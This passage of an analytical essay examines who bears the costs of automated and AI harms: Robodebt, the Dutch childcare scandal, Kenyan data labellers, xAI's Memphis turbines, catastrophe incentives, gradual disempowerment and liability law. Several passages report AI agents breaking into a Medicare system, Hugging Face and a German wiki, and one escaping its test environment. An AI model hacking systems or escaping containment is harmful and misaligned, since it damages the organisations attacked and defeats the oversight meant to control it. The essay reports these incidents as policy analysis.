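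The contrast fits the claim about victims. The cryptographic flaws endangered the two companies and the government that regulates them, while the Medicare break-in harmed a foreign agency with little power over OpenAI. But researchers who find a mathematical flaw know about it at once, whereas OpenAI found the break-in during a review of "billions" of past runs. OpenAI was also slow to notice an attack on an American company. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took a week to notice that one of its agents had broken into the technology firm Hugging Face, and by then others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI.

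Slow detection cannot explain at least 29 days of the Australian delay. Embarrassment could, because a company invites blame by reporting its own break-in but earns credit for reporting a flaw in everybody's cryptography. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) writes that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. The two companies are keeping their discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the report on cryptography was. A better comparison would be a break-in at an American agency that the same review had uncovered.

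### Claimants, labellers and neighbours

Automated decisions about welfare benefits have harmed people with much less influence than a government. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme called Robodebt to look for overpaid benefits. The software, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had reported no income. The agency then demanded repayment, and the claimant had to disprove the debt.

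Automation let the Australian welfare agency behind the Robodebt scheme accuse far more people of owing money. The agency had been checking about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the scheme handled that many in a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, but the agency used it until a court case in late 2019. By then it had claimed A$1.76bn from about 433,000 people and collected A$751m. The government repaid the money and added A$112m in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475m.

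Dutch tax officials wrongly treated at least 26,000 parents as childcare-benefit cheats and often demanded tens of thousands of euros back. From 2013 a self-learning model helped them choose which claims to check, and it counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials took more than 1,000 children of affected families into care. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each family €30,000. Two months later the prime minister's party won the election, so voters did little to punish it.

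In both countries, taxpayers paid for the errors, not the officials who made them. The victims mostly faced the agency alone for years before they won with the help of courts, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament. The EU's AI Act will impose safety duties on systems that decide who gets public benefits, but the law that banned undressing apps also postponed those duties until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

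Investing in one group's safety can put another group at risk. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, to have Kenyan workers label passages describing murder, torture and child abuse, so that a filter trained on the labels could keep such text from ChatGPT's users. Some of the labellers said the reading had traumatized them. OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, so the labellers earned little or no extra for the danger.

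Sama ended the work early in 2022. Workers who had checked Facebook posts for Sama have had more success. In 2024 a Kenyan appeal court ruled that they could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. Very few workers in earlier cases of exported hazards could sue a foreign company in their own courts.

In 2024, xAI opened a data centre near Boxtown, a largely Black neighbourhood in south Memphis, and powered it partly with gas turbines. Aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35 of them. The company had no air permit and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. That July, about a year after the first turbines started running, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls. In January 2026 the EPA made clear that temporary turbines need permits too. The city's air tests found no dangerous levels of pollution, but did not measure ozone.

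Studies of hazardous-waste plants found similar neighbourhoods around them, but we can't tell from one data centre why xAI chose this site. Speed alone could explain the choice, since xAI took over an empty appliance factory and had the first computers running in about four months. The neighbours also had some power to resist, having defeated an oil pipeline in 2021 after a company representative described its route as the "point of least resistance". For its next Memphis data centre, xAI installed turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit.

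### When the developers could be among the dead

If people lost control of a very capable AI system, its developers would be in as much danger as anyone else. The exposure version therefore predicts that developers will spend heavily to prevent this if, unlike the *Titanic*'s owners, they believe in the danger. Many say they do. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% on most versions of the question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

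Spending has not clearly followed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Competition can explain this even if the developers are sincere. Suppose five companies each add a 2% chance of catastrophe, for a combined chance of 9.6%. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 7.8%, so its staff still face about four-fifths of the danger and the company has lost its business. If its customers and engineers move to a rival that then speeds up, the chance may not fall at all.

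Executives' fear for their own lives is also a weak incentive compared with the money at stake. If ten executives would each pay $100m to avoid certain death, cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10m to them together. A company with $50bn in yearly revenue takes in that much within two hours. The same cut would prevent 80 million expected deaths worldwide. Executives may care about those people too, but then concern for others drives the spending far more than their own exposure does.

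On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

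OpenAI can point to one real sacrifice. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and it said the pause hurt it competitively. It is hard to judge how much, because the company was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

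A company that is only waiting for its rivals to act should welcome a law that binds them all, as with the railroads and their brakes. Brockman has been a main funder of Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100m. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. The group says it wants one national standard instead of many state ones, as some railroads did in the 1890s. The funders' response to a proposal for a binding national limit with inspectors would show whether they meant it.

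### Institutions that need people less

People can also lose protection without a sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, companies and states would lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. People would also lose the ability to strike, and a government with automated police could stop protests before they grew.

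Almost everyone would be in the position of the Bhopal neighbours, whom the plant did not need. The wage channel would disappear first, since a firm that employs nobody has no workers to attract. People would keep their rights to vote and sue only on paper. Later generations would suffer most, since the loss could be permanent, according to Kulveit and colleagues, who admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

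The main real-world comparison Kulveit and colleagues make is with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Some researchers have found that oil holds back democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that rising oil income did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Older Americans are another counterexample. Most no longer work, but in 2003 they made the EPA stop assigning a lower value to their lives. They could do this because they vote, though Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state that doesn't need its citizens could eventually ignore their votes.

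*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios describe societies reaching catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people would organize, and that their expectations about AI could cause conflict long before the technology made them powerless. The history of safety laws partly supports this, since campaigners such as Plimsoll won protection for people with little influence. But most of those people could refuse to work or had the sympathy of voters whom the government needed, so past campaigns are weaker evidence about a state that needed neither workers nor voters.

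### What makes developers pay

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make developers pay for more of the harm their AI causes. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when nobody knows what careful AI development requires. Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. According to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026), he would also require developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models became more dangerous.

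Strict liability is not enough for the largest risks, because a company worth $1tn that causes $20tn of harm can pay at most 5% of it, and there may be no court left to make it pay. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a system does $10m of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $20tn catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $20bn, of which the company could have paid only $1bn. A court would award the other $19bn as punitive damages, on top of $10m in compensation.

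This gives companies a reason to prevent small accidents, which may not be the same as preventing large ones. In a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warning signs and leave the larger danger in place. Courts would therefore have to set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention also reduces the chance of catastrophe. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI says that liability also has trouble with a catastrophe that gives no warning, and that it cannot make a company that sets off a race pay for the harm that follows when the leading companies speed up and take less care.

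In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and standard wording for such exclusions became available in January 2026. Without cover, a large developer would bear more of the harm itself and a small one might go bankrupt, and neither would have an insurer checking its precautions. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, warned Californian policymakers that without liability, insurance will probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, because companies that aren't liable have little to insure against.

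Fines are small so far. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, will require developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1m, down from the $10m that legislators first approved. For a company with $50bn in yearly revenue, $1m is 0.002% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $3.5bn for supplying a system that undresses people in photographs.

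The fines punish different things, and a developer that caused deaths in New York could still face lawsuits. The 72-hour deadline may matter more than the fine, since OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare break-in after recording it. But under the Act, incident reports go to New York officials, and Australia would depend on those officials to pass them on.
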